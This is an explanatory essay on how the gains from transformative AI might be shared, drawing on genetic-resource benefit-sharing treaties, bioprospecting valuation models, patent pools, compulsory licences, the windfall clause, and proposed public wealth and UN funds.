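# Sharing the gains from transformative AI: lessons from genetic resources, patent pools and compulsory licences

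## What there is to share and how it has been shared before

Benefit sharing means passing part of the gains from a resource or technology to people who do not control it. Governments have tried it with plants, microbes and medicines for decades, and people have since proposed it for artificial intelligence. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) found calls for it from people who otherwise disagree. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, listed "broadly distributed benefits" first among the principles in its 2018 charter. The United Nations' advisory body on AI wants sharing to support development, while officials around Donald Trump have wanted American AI in emerging markets to counter rival powers. Much of the argument is about transformative AI, meaning future AI capable enough to change the economy as much as the industrial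 revolution did.

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) make the broadest moral argument for sharing the gains. They hold that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to it. They offer no detailed plan for this, and working one out is most of the difficulty. Any plan depends first on what there is to share.

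### Four kinds of gain

The gains from AI are company profits, tax revenue, cheaper or better services for users, and the ability to build the technology oneself. Without intervention, these gains go to different places.

Profits go to shareholders, and frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, can now have very large revenue. According to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was running at $105 billion a year by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. That total mixes two accounting methods, because Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its own share. The same update puts the whole generative AI market at nearly $200 billion a year, around a thousandth of the world economy.

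Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, but its profit was much smaller. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an analysis of the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public, put its adjusted operating income for those six months at $1.62 billion. Under standard accounting rules Anthropic lost $80 billion, though most of that was a paper loss from changes in the value of notes that convert into shares. A tenth of the adjusted income would be $162 million, which is not much to divide among the world's poor. Investors expected the share sale to value the company at $1.8 to $2.0 trillion, far more than its income, and that wealth belongs to its shareholders.

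Very few people decide what a company like Anthropic gives away. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company of its seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, while a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board.

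Tax revenue from a company's profits goes more to the countries where it has offices than to those where it has customers. Hebous, Crowley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Taxing Cross-Border Services*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, that under the norm in tax treaties since 1928, a country may tax a foreign firm's business profits only if the firm has enough of a physical presence there. A company can sell chatbot subscriptions in a country without an office there. East Money (2026) reported in a wire item on Anthropic's IPO filing that about a third of the company's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. Governments negotiated a plan, Pillar One, to move some taxing rights to the countries where customers live, but it has stalled, and it would have covered less than 2 percent of global profits. A country can still charge value-added tax on digital services that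 its residents buy from abroad, the approach Hebous and colleagues prefer, but this taxes consumption and does not change where the developer's profit is taxed.

A single government may collect little by taxing foreign digital companies, as Kenya's experience shows. Kenya has no tax treaty with the United States, so the treaty rule does not constrain it, and since 2021 it has taxed foreign digital providers on their Kenyan revenue. These taxes raised a combined $12 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights* (2026), while Kenya expects its digital economy to contribute $5 billion to national output by 2028. Human Rights Watch attributes the low revenue to weak enforcement against companies based abroad and to pressure from Washington, which has led other countries to withdraw similar taxes.

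Consumer surplus is the difference between what a service is worth to its users and what they pay for it. The working paper *What is Generative AI Worth?* measures it through online choice experiments, which tested how much money samples of American adults would accept to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Across 115 million adult users, the March 2026 average comes to $172 billion a year. The median was only $11.40, so a small group of people who value the tools very highly accounts for much of the total. Still, American users alone seem to gain nearly as much as the whole industry takes in worldwide, and a levy on profits cannot reach this gain because it never passes through a company's accounts.

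These gains also reach countries that don't build the models. In Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), the United Arab Emirates leads the world, with 70.1 percent of working-age people using AI. The United States ranks 21st, at 31.3 percent. A country can evidently get much of this kind of gain without a frontier developer of its own, but its people need devices and a connection, and two billion people have no internet access. AI use stood at 27.5 percent in the Global North and 15.4 percent in the Global South, and the gap was widening. Dennis and colleagues also point out that AI which automates labour could erode the advantage many poorer countries now have in labour-intensive work. Buyers would then get cheaper services, but the people who used to provide them would lose income.

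Only a few places can build frontier models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The research group Epoch AI picks these models by hand, so the list is not exhaustive. Companies made 87 of the 95 models on their own, and universities made one. Four companies (OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Anthropic) account for about half of the total.

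Computing power is at least as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025. Even the leaders depend on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip.

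Open-weight models allow something between using AI and building it. Anyone can download a model's trained parameters, run it and adapt it without asking its maker. But being able to run a model doesn't mean being able to make the next one. By Stanford HAI's count, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

### Why genetic resources are a natural comparison

A genetic resource is plant, animal or microbial material whose genes have actual or potential value. Much of the world's variety in this material is in tropical countries, but most of the companies that turn it into medicines, seeds and cosmetics are based elsewhere. The textbook example is the Madagascar periwinkle, from which chemists extracted two cancer drugs, vinblastine and vincristine. The American company Eli Lilly sold both drugs from the early 1960s, and no rule at the time obliged it to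 pay Madagascar anything. It was also unclear whether Madagascar was the country to pay, since the plant had long since spread through the tropics and the leaves that led Canadian researchers to vinblastine came from Jamaica.

AI training data resembles genetic resources such as leaves. People in nearly every country produced the text, pictures and recordings on which developers train their models, but companies in two countries make most of the models.

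The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity was an attempt to set rules for sharing the gains from genetic resources. Before it, collectors had generally treated wild plants and microbes as free to take. The Convention recognised each state's authority over the genetic resources in its territory and in return asked states not to restrict access needlessly. A user, meaning a firm or researcher who works with a genetic resource, needs the informed consent of the provider, the country or community it comes from. The two sides then agree on terms, which include a fair share of the research results and of any commercial gain. Rules of this kind are called access and benefit-sharing, or ABS. Poorer countries got a claim on future products, richer ones got a promise of access, and both were supposed to get conservation, because income from a forest would be a reason to preserve it. The Convention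 opened for signature at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, took effect at the end of 1993 and now has 196 parties. The United States signed but never ratified it, partly over the rules on sharing the benefits of biotechnology, so the home of most frontier AI developers is outside the main precedent. The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 turned the bargain into more detailed obligations.

### Three older tools

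The other precedents come from patent law, and they are easier to understand when compared with what inventors did without it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe how the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, hiding them under surgical drapes during births. Other doctors got a similar instrument only after a Flemish surgeon published his own design in 1723.

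A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention for a limited time, usually twenty years, in exchange for publishing how it works instead of keeping it secret. The right applies only in the country that grants it. A licence is permission to use the invention, and a royalty is the payment for that permission, commonly a percentage of sales or a fixed sum per unit. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt. Volvo patented the design but let every other manufacturer use it without paying, in effect licensing it worldwide with no royalty.

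Volvo did this of its own accord. The older tools deal with owners and users who need some arrangement before they will share.

A *benefit-sharing treaty* gives access to a resource on the condition that users share what they gain from it. Suppose a cosmetics firm wants to test an extract from a shrub that grows in one country. Under a treaty like the Convention on Biological Diversity, the firm first asks that country's government for permission, and the two might agree on a fee for each sample and 1 percent of sales of any resulting face cream.

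A *patent pool* is a body that gathers patent rights from several owners and licenses them on standard terms. In 1917 the United States needed warplanes, and the Wright and Curtiss companies held rival patents on controlling aircraft in flight. American manufacturers put their patents into one association, whose members paid a set fee per aircraft and could use every patent in the pool. Pools usually use voluntary licences, which a patent's owner grants by agreement.

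Under a *compulsory licence*, a government permits someone else to use a patent without the owner's agreement, usually for a royalty that the government sets. Brazil issued one in 2007 for efavirenz, an HIV drug patented by Merck, and set the royalty at 1.5 percent. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, TRIPS, which sets minimum patent standards for the organisation's members, allows such licences under certain conditions.

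All of these arrangements have transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, negotiating, tracking use and enforcing a deal, apart from the payment itself. The cosmetics firm has to find out which ministry or village can give consent, hire lawyers, and keep records of every sample it passes to a laboratory. If that costs $60,000 and the royalties would have come to $50,000, there is no deal, even though both sides wanted one.

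### Four views on AI

Some people who want to spread the gains from AI would pay those who supplied the data. They argue that writers, artists, annotators and language communities gave developers their raw material, and so have the same sort of claim as the provider of a plant. Others would have developers pay into a pooled fund with common rules instead of making a separate contract with every claimant. A well-known version is the windfall clause, a developer's promise to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extremely large. Nobody has to prove a contribution to benefit from such a fund, which fits Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's claim that the gains belong to everyone.

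A third group cares less about revenue than about the technology, and wants computing power, access to models or open-weight releases for countries that lack them. Others doubt that AI needs a special scheme. They expect competition to lower prices and spread AI across borders as it did other software, with each government taxing and spending as it sees fit. Dennis and colleagues list this possible redundancy first among the challenges to benefit sharing, and note that by January 2025 people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

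Much of the disagreement is over facts. Paying data suppliers or filling a fund makes sense only if the money collected exceeds the transaction costs. Someone must also be able to enforce payment, even though a developer can sell in a hundred countries from offices in a few and its home government may take its side. Those who want to share the technology itself have to show that access can be shared at all. A patent pool licenses inventions that their owners have already published, but much of what goes into a frontier model is unpublished. Dennis and colleagues also warn that wider access could spread dangerous capabilities.

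The last dispute is over how much sharing the gains would reduce innovation. Developers who expect to give up part of their returns may invest less, and the investments are large. Anthropic alone has signed contracts for $630 billion of computing capacity and equipment, 70 percent of which it cannot cancel. Supporters of the windfall clause argue that a charge on only extreme profits would hardly affect investment, while people who trust markets suspect that developers would invest less.

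## The claim of those who supplied the data

A language model learns to write by predicting text that other people wrote, and an image generator learns from other people's pictures. Because neither could exist without this material, people who want developers to pay for data conclude that its suppliers, rich or poor, have a right to part of the proceeds.

AI developers relied heavily on scraped web collections such as Common Crawl and LAION-5B. *From scraping to ethical sharing* (2026), an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that such scraping was often done without explicit consent or compensation.

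### Scraping and biopiracy

Some critics compare this with biopiracy, their word for profiting from a community's genetic material or knowledge without its consent. Jim Thomas, a former research director of the campaign organisation ETC Group, thinks the two have already merged. His *Large Looting Models* describes models that learn from genetic sequences instead of text and then propose new proteins or viruses for a laboratory to build. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, and the chip maker Nvidia developed one such model, Evo 2, and trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the units of DNA, from more than 100,000 species. The sequences came from public sources, but somebody had first collected the samples from farmers, patients or other communities, and Thomas sees no sign that the Arc Institute tried to negotiate with any of them.

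The Nagoya Protocol clearly covers physical samples, but governments still disagree about whether its duties extend to digital sequence information (DSI), which is genetic data held in databases. Researchers increasingly work with DSI, which they can use without the physical sample. Third World Network's *Access to Digital Sequence Information (DSI)*, an advocacy group's comparison of several databases, found that they let people download data anonymously, did not check whether right holders had consented, and shared no benefits with the countries of origin. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the "data commons" used to train general-purpose AI models may be analogous to genetic resources.

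*AI's Large Looting Models*, Thomas's case study for ETC Group and the Indian organisation IT for Change, argues that communities should be paid for their data and keep control over it after they first agree to its use. They could set limits, withdraw permission, or demand a share when someone puts the data to a new use. Withdrawal would be hard to carry out because, as Thomas writes, nobody outside the company can track or retrieve a sequence once it is part of a model. In practice, a community could refuse only the next round of training.

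One British company, Basecamp Research, already trains AI models on its own database, which it fills largely through agreements with communities and national parks, and it promises them a small part of the profit from any product. Thomas argues that the money paid so far amounts to wages for collecting samples, and that outsiders can't check which community's sequences led to which product. He also thinks the database itself is the valuable asset at present, because it attracts investors long before there is a drug to sell, and the communities have no share in it.

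Other communities have written their own licences. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days in 2018 to build speech recognition for the Māori language. Its Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence treats Te Hiku as the guardian of the data, not its owner, and requires that benefits flow back to the people it came from. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, from the University of Pretoria, gives users of African datasets in developing countries open terms and asks users in richer countries to share benefits in return. Licences like these bind only the people who accept them, and a developer who can find similar material elsewhere does not need to accept.

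### Following data through a model

Contracts with suppliers also need a way to link a supplier's data to a product that earns money. ABS rules assume that someone can trace a resource from its origin to the product. Lawson, Englezos and Rourke (2025), in *Access and benefit sharing biological materials for machines*, examine that assumption for AI developers. Developers train a model on some data and test it on other data, and they or their customers apply the finished model to more data. A provider could have a claim at each stage. But training a deep neural network turns the data into numerical weights spread over many layers, and nobody can reliably say which source was responsible for a particular output.

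Lawson and colleagues think ABS might still work if developers could explain outputs well enough. Each owner could contract for the data the model actually used, and owners whose data had more influence would get a larger share. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025) describes a possible method, which estimates which training examples were most responsible for a response. A developer could run it internally and credit royalties accordingly, without negotiating licence fees up front. The method would have to use little enough compute to run at the scale of a commercial model, and auditors might need access to check the results.

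Without good explanations, every owner will tend to make a broad claim on whatever the model produces. If a model were trained on a thousand collections and the owner of each claimed 1 percent of its revenue, the claims would add up to ten times that revenue. Lawson and colleagues warn of a "tragedy of the anti-commons", in which so many owners can block a resource that people underuse it. They also point out that most of the data in large biological datasets probably has no identifiable owner. Someone must have had the original sample, though, and could still come forward.

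The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity accepted in 2022 that tracking all DSI was not practical. Two years later, in decision 16/2, they asked companies that benefit from DSI to pay into the shared Cali Fund instead of making a contract with each country. An annex to the decision names six sectors that may benefit "directly or indirectly". The economist Joseph Vogel, who reproduces the list in a commentary, complains that those words could cover almost any sector. The last entry covers information, scientific and technical services related to DSI, "including artificial intelligence". A company that sells access to a protein-design model clearly fits, but a general chatbot is a harder case because the entry covers only services related to DSI.

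The list is only indicative, and the decision as a whole is not strictly binding. In *New Pathways towards Sharing Benefits from the Use of Digital Sequence Information*, von Kries (2026), who took part in the talks for Germany's nature conservation agency, describes the decision as a strong commitment by states. Thomas thinks it may be the first international UN decision to accept that AI companies should pay for training data, and that it could set a precedent for creative work. He still considers it a step backwards, because under the fund a community can no longer refuse access or set terms, as it might once have done.

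### What one more species is worth

Even if the law gave every supplier the right to refuse access or name a price, most might still get very little, because a supplier whose contribution has many substitutes can charge only for what that contribution adds.

Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996), in *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, worked this out for drug companies. In their model a company is looking for one product and tests species in turn until one works. Each test costs c, each species has the same chance p of success, and a success is worth R. If there are already N species to test, one more is worth

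v = (pR − c) × (1 − p)ᴺ

The first part is the expected profit from testing the extra species. The second is the probability that all the others fail, because the company needs the extra one only in that case.

Suppose a company can win a $1 million prize by finding a useful species, and tests cost nothing. If each species has a 1 in 10 chance of success, a company with no other species would pay up to $100,000 for one. If it already had ten, it would pay about $35,000 for another, and if it had a hundred, $2.66, since one of the hundred would almost certainly work. If each species instead had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the first would be worth only $1,000, and another on top of ten thousand would be worth about 5 cents. *Biodiversity Prospecting*, Simpson's 1997 magazine article for Resources for the Future, gives the example of caffeine, which is in both tea and coffee, so a company that has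 found it in one doesn't need the other.

Costello and Ward (2006), in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation*, list the inputs that Simpson and colleagues used: 250,000 plant species, $3,600 per test, a prize of $450 million and a chance of success of 12 in a million. A test has an expected payoff of $5,400, or $1,800 after its cost. One more species adds value only if all 250,000 others fail, which has about a 5 percent chance, so it is worth about $90 per search. Simpson and colleagues chose the chance of success that maximizes this value. With about ten searches a year for ever and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the species is worth roughly $9,400 today. Preserving one more hectare saves only a tiny fraction of a species on average, so even in western Ecuador, the richest area in the study, the value of preserving a hectare was $21.

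On the same inputs, the right to search the whole collection of 250,000 species is worth far more, about $143 million per search, or an average of $570 per species. Simpson and Sedjo (1996), in *Investments in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation*, compare this with the old puzzle about diamonds and water, in which everyone needs water but it is so plentiful that one more litre is cheap. They also doubt that spending more on testing would help the owners of species, because if the last species were worth much, drug companies would already have paid to reach it sooner.

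### Do better leads change the answer?

Rausser and Small (1999), in *Valuing Research Leads*, objected that nobody searches in random order. Biologists know that plants in rainforests and deserts tend to produce more chemical defences, and one anticoagulant reached approval for human trials after researchers had screened the venom of only seventy snake species. Companies also sign contracts that share part of their profits in return for access to particular places, which they would have little reason to do if every species were equally promising.

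In Rausser and Small's model, a good lead is valuable because it saves the cost of failed tests. Suppose a test costs $3,600, ordinary plants are in unlimited supply, and one plant is 50 times as likely to succeed as any other. That plant is worth 49 avoided tests, or about $176,000. More ordinary plants don't lower its value, and a bigger payoff from a successful drug doesn't raise it. Cheaper testing reduces it, so at $36 a test the plant is worth only about $1,800. In the version published in 2000, Rausser and Small put the value of a hectare in western Ecuador at $9,177, which suggested that drug research might pay for conservation after all.

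Costello and Ward tested whether the smarter search explained why Rausser and Small's value was so far above $21. They kept Rausser and Small's inputs but searched in random order, and the value fell only to $8,836. Searching in the worst possible order still gave $8,455. Nearly all the difference came from the inputs, above all the number of species. Rausser and Small had counted only the 39,605 species inside the most biodiverse areas, leaving out plants elsewhere that could also yield a drug, and that alone multiplied the value by 12.5.

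Costello and Ward then took ranges for each input from published research and other sources. Their average estimate for the richest region was $1.23 a hectare. When they assumed that some species were more promising than others and that the company tested those first, the average rose to $14. Better information therefore raises the estimate, but still leaves it far too low to stop a farmer clearing the land. The average would rise much further, to about $700, if extinction left only 62,500 plant species.

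### One writer, one country

The formula does not apply directly to AI developers, because they are not looking for a single hit, but a model already trained on a huge amount of text also gains little from a small addition. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) similarly argues that one person's brain recordings cannot support an AI system, while the combined recordings of tens of thousands of people can support a very valuable one.

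Suppose a developer trains on equal amounts of writing from a billion people, and each doubling of the text adds $1 billion to the value of the model. Leaving out one writer would cost the developer about $1.44, less than any contract with that writer would cost. If the writer asked for $50, the developer would do without the text. Leaving out a country that supplied 1 percent of the text would cost about $14.5 million. That is enough to negotiate over, but a country that asked for more would risk exclusion too.

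Some data has fewer substitutes. English text on general subjects is plentiful, but labelled recordings of Māori speech are scarce, which gives Te Hiku's licence some force. Like the owner of a promising plant, Te Hiku could see its advantage shrink if developers found a cheaper way to get good speech data. Small languages also usually have small markets, so a developer could decide to leave them out. But some industry leaders have warned of "peak data", a coming shortage of good training material, which would let suppliers charge more.

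Companies that control large collections of data can already charge a lot for access. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) cites press reports that Reddit, the discussion site, put its data licensing income at $203 million and that Google agreed to a $60 million deal for Reddit's data. Reddit received this money, although its users wrote the posts.

This arithmetic is compatible with the view that suppliers have a right to a share. It predicts what they could get by bargaining separately, and a low price may only reflect their weak bargaining power. It is much stronger evidence against the hope that individual consent and contracts would bring them a substantial income.

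### Bounded openness

Vogel, of the University of Puerto Rico, proposes that the suppliers stop competing with one another under a plan he calls "bounded openness over natural information". He acknowledges that it would create a cartel. By Simpson and colleagues' figures, the owners of 250,000 species could together get about $22 million per search if each bargained alone, while a single seller of all the species could ask for up to $143 million.

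Under bounded openness, anyone may use genetic material or sequences without a prior contract, and nobody owes anything until a product protected by intellectual property succeeds commercially. The seller then pays a royalty. Vogel, Jiménez-Revelles and Maldonado-Ramírez de Arellano (2024), in *Decision 15/9 and the Nagoya Protocol*, want the royalty to capture some of the economic rent, which they define as the difference between what buyers pay and what they would pay in a competitive market. The drop in a drug's price after its patent expires gives an idea of the size of this rent. The royalty does not depend on which country a sample came from, so no country can attract companies by charging less.

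The rate is the same for every supplier but varies between products. Vogel would set it higher where buyers have few alternatives, and he expects rates in the high single digits and sometimes above 10 percent. Nothing would be due on off-patent medicines. The money would go to all the countries where species with the useful genetic information live, in proportion to each country's share of the habitat. For species that live everywhere, it would go to institutions that study and classify species.

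One of Vogel and colleagues' imagined cases is a cancer drug based on the naked mole rat. With annual sales of $1 billion and a royalty of 8 percent, Ethiopia would get $36 million a year (45 percent of the royalty), Kenya $26.4 million (33 percent) and Somalia $17.6 million (22 percent). On the same sales, the rate of 0.1 percent of revenue in decision 16/2 would raise $1 million in total. The countries' shares are only illustrative, because they are based on habitat areas that Vogel and colleagues got from ChatGPT.

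A cartel is weak if an important supplier stays outside it. The United States is not a party to the Convention, and Rausser and Small noted that its park service was granting about 25 permits a year to collect biological samples in Yellowstone, whose hot springs hold unusually diverse bacteria. Vogel proposes that member countries charge a tariff, equal to the royalty, on patented drugs from countries outside the Convention.

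A similar scheme for AI would let developers train on public data without asking and charge them once a model made money. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar proposed something close to this in 2023, with a public trust that would license web data to developers for a percentage of their revenue. The trust could collect the money without having to show which text led to which answer. Dividing it would be harder than with the mole rat, whose habitat can be mapped, because the same fact may appear on ten thousand websites in forty languages. Developers also protect their models largely by secrecy, so the royalty would probably have to be charged on revenue instead of on patented products.

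Even a successful cartel might not bring each supplier much. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning money at a rate of $105 billion a year. An 8 percent royalty on that would raise $8.4 billion a year, about a dollar for every person alive. If nobody can measure who contributed what, the obvious way to share the money is to ignore contributions, which in effect makes it a common fund.

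## A common fund paid by AI developers

A common fund for AI would work much like the Cali Fund for genetic data. Developers, or the countries where they are based, would pay in under one rule. The proposals differ mainly in whether the fund would collect profits, shares or donations, and in who would benefit.

### The windfall clause

Researchers at the University of Oxford proposed the windfall clause as a binding promise and sketched how much a developer would owe (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020, *The Windfall Clause*). They measure a company's pre-tax profit against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, and roughly define a windfall as a profit of at least 1 percent of that total.

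Their sample schedule works like income tax, with a higher rate on each further band of profit:

| Band of profit, as a share of world product | Share of the profit in that band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world product is $100 trillion, a round figure somewhat below today's, and one company's profit is 2 percent of that, or $2 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $100 billion, 1 percent on the next $900 billion ($9 billion), and 20 percent on the last $1 trillion ($200 billion). The total of $209 billion is 0.209 percent of world product and about 10 percent of the company's profit. It would come to about $25 a year for every person alive.

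O'Keefe and colleagues tied the bands to gross world product because a profit that looks enormous today might be ordinary in a much larger economy. Each higher rate applies only to the profit inside its band, so a company always keeps part of any extra dollar it earns. The 1 percent band is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity. That band would let everyone practise with small sums, and a company that had paid for years would find it hard to argue later that it never meant the promise to be binding.

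These thresholds are very high. In 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the 1 percent band, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the 20 percent band. Anthropic would owe nothing until its adjusted operating income grew to about thirty times its level in the first half of 2026.

The schedule also raises much less if the profit is spread across several companies. If ten companies each made $200 billion, their combined profit would again be $2 trillion. Each would owe 1 percent of its second $100 billion, so the fund would get $10 billion instead of $209 billion.

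The promise would be a contract between the developer and a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and spends it. Courts in Delaware, where more large American companies incorporate than in any other state, accept corporate gifts that are reasonable and serve the company's interests. Judges have used the limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10 percent of taxable income, as a guide to what is reasonable. Under the promise, a company that earned 2 percent of world product would give slightly more than that limit.

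O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when it was signed. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, which would have been absurd pay for the head of a company that size, but they were worth far less when Facebook issued them.

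### Signing before anyone has won

The same reasoning supports an early promise. While nobody knows which company will succeed, each can promise a share of its future earnings at little expected cost. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, when world product might be $268 trillion. If it succeeded, it would owe $488 billion a year. They assume the payments continue forever, discount them by 10 percent a year and multiply the total by the 1 percent chance, which gives an expected cost today of $649 million. Gilead, a drug company and the largest corporate donor of 2015, donated about that much every year and a half.

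The cost rises quickly as a windfall gets closer. By the same method, a company that saw a 20 percent chance of the same profits starting in ten years would face an expected cost of about $340 billion, which its directors could hardly describe to a court as a minor expense. The share price investors expect for Anthropic implies a real chance of very large profits, so the cheapest time to sign has probably passed for the leading developers.

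A company would still need a reason to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the promise would please customers, help with hiring and make governments less likely to seize or heavily tax the company. These benefits would start at once, years before any large payment. They also doubt that a company that refused could keep a windfall, since mass unemployment alongside such profits would create strong pressure for new taxes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, modelled companies competing to build transformative AI and stressed that each must also believe the others will keep their promises.

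Investors might prefer a rival that had not signed the clause, because it could pay them more. O'Keefe and colleagues think a company could avoid this by donating shares instead of cash and then selling new shares that get paid first. They admit that the clause might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably distorted investment.

The effect on innovation depends on how large the company already is. A project that returns 20 percent a year before tax returns 15 percent after a 25 percent corporate tax. If the company also gives away 20 percent of its after-tax profit, the return falls to 12 percent, and at the top rate of 50 percent it falls to 7.5 percent. Few companies would accept 7.5 percent if investors wanted 10 percent. But the top rate applies only to profits above a tenth of world product, and a small developer deciding whether to build its next model is very unlikely to pay even the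 20 percent rate.

### Breaking the promise

A company can also sign and then avoid paying. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova considers the original clause "likely insufficient" because companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits. A developer that spends most of its income on research and computing power could stay below the threshold for years.

O'Keefe and colleagues addressed some of these problems. The contract could count the profits of every subsidiary, wherever it earned them. If the company sold the technology to another that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit. But a contract with a company does not bind its staff, who can leave and start another company, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI.

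O'Keefe and colleagues also suggested basing the payment on a company's stock market value, which managers are reluctant to push down. But a company could then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

OpenAI, which helped to fund the 2020 report, had already made a similar promise. From 2019 it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first round, and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it removed the caps in a restructuring that gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26 percent. The nonprofit may do well from this, but it is no longer entitled to nearly all of an extreme profit. A windfall clause might be harder to rewrite, because the distributor would be an outside party that could sue.

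Suing might not be enough, because a company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might defeat its opponents in court or bribe officials. One of their remedies is to give the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in the lawsuit.

Governments might also take the money first. A private contract cannot stop a state from taxing a windfall, and the state would probably spend most of the money on its own citizens. O’Keefe and colleagues suggest that an independent body could decide whether a tax was fair enough to replace the promised payment. They also expect that seizing a company that had promised to share its profits with the world would anger other countries. Their anger is a weak deterrent, especially if those countries had to bring their claims in the courts of the government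 that took the money.

### Public wealth funds

A fund could own shares in AI companies instead of waiting for their profits. Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the nonprofit Windfall Trust, points out that shares are a legal claim on future value and harder to evade than a pledge. But the public would have to get the shares before private investors owned them all, and guess whether the gains will go to AI developers, cloud providers, chipmakers or the companies that use AI to replace workers.

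In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and businesses that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government* describes a plan for OpenAI to start the fund by donating shares to the federal government. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), the talks were still very preliminary in July, and the aim was for other AI companies to give similar stakes.

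Senator Bernie Sanders wants much more, half the stock of every major AI company. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also warned against nationalisation. Scott Stanford objects, in the op-ed *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, that all these plans leave the shares with the government. Axios noted that a government that owned part of OpenAI would also profit from the models it might need to restrict.

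Even a 5 percent stake would pay each person little at first. If Anthropic were worth $2 trillion, the stake would be worth $100 billion. A fund that paid out 4 percent of that each year would distribute $4 billion, which is about $12 for each American or about 50 cents for each person in the world. Alaska's oil fund, which Yelizarova cites as a model, typically pays each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 a year.

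These American plans would pay Americans. The Windfall Trust wants payments to cross borders, starting with the poorest people and building up to an income floor for everyone. About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, according to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh. If the $209 billion from the windfall clause example went only to them, each would receive about $250 a year, raising their income by more than a fifth.

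Nobody has yet built such a fund. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, developed the Windfall Trust project and began turning it into a separate organisation in late 2024. So far the Trust has worked mainly on research and policy. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a collection of policy options for governments, and OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* lists a Windfall Trust project on national working groups.

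Yelizarova also looks at how earlier payment schemes fared. Alaska's government can reduce the oil dividend when its budget is short, whereas tribal law protects the casino dividends of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a Native American nation in North Carolina. In the 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many people who needed cash sold them cheaply to brokers. Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme, which Yelizarova attributes to public education and a steadier economy. A global fund that gave people shares they could sell would also risk having them sold cheaply for cash, especially if it started with the poorest.

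### A fund at the United Nations

The United Nations has proposed a smaller fund with a narrower purpose. In 2024 its member states asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). An advisory body had recommended a Global Fund on AI, and Guterres called for such a fund at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). It would pay for training, data and affordable computing power, so people would benefit through better services and work instead of a regular payment.

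Guterres described the $3 billion target as less than 1 percent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true only if the company's revenue is above $300 billion. The target is nearly 3 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning a year by August 2026, and about $1.50 for each of the two billion people without internet access.

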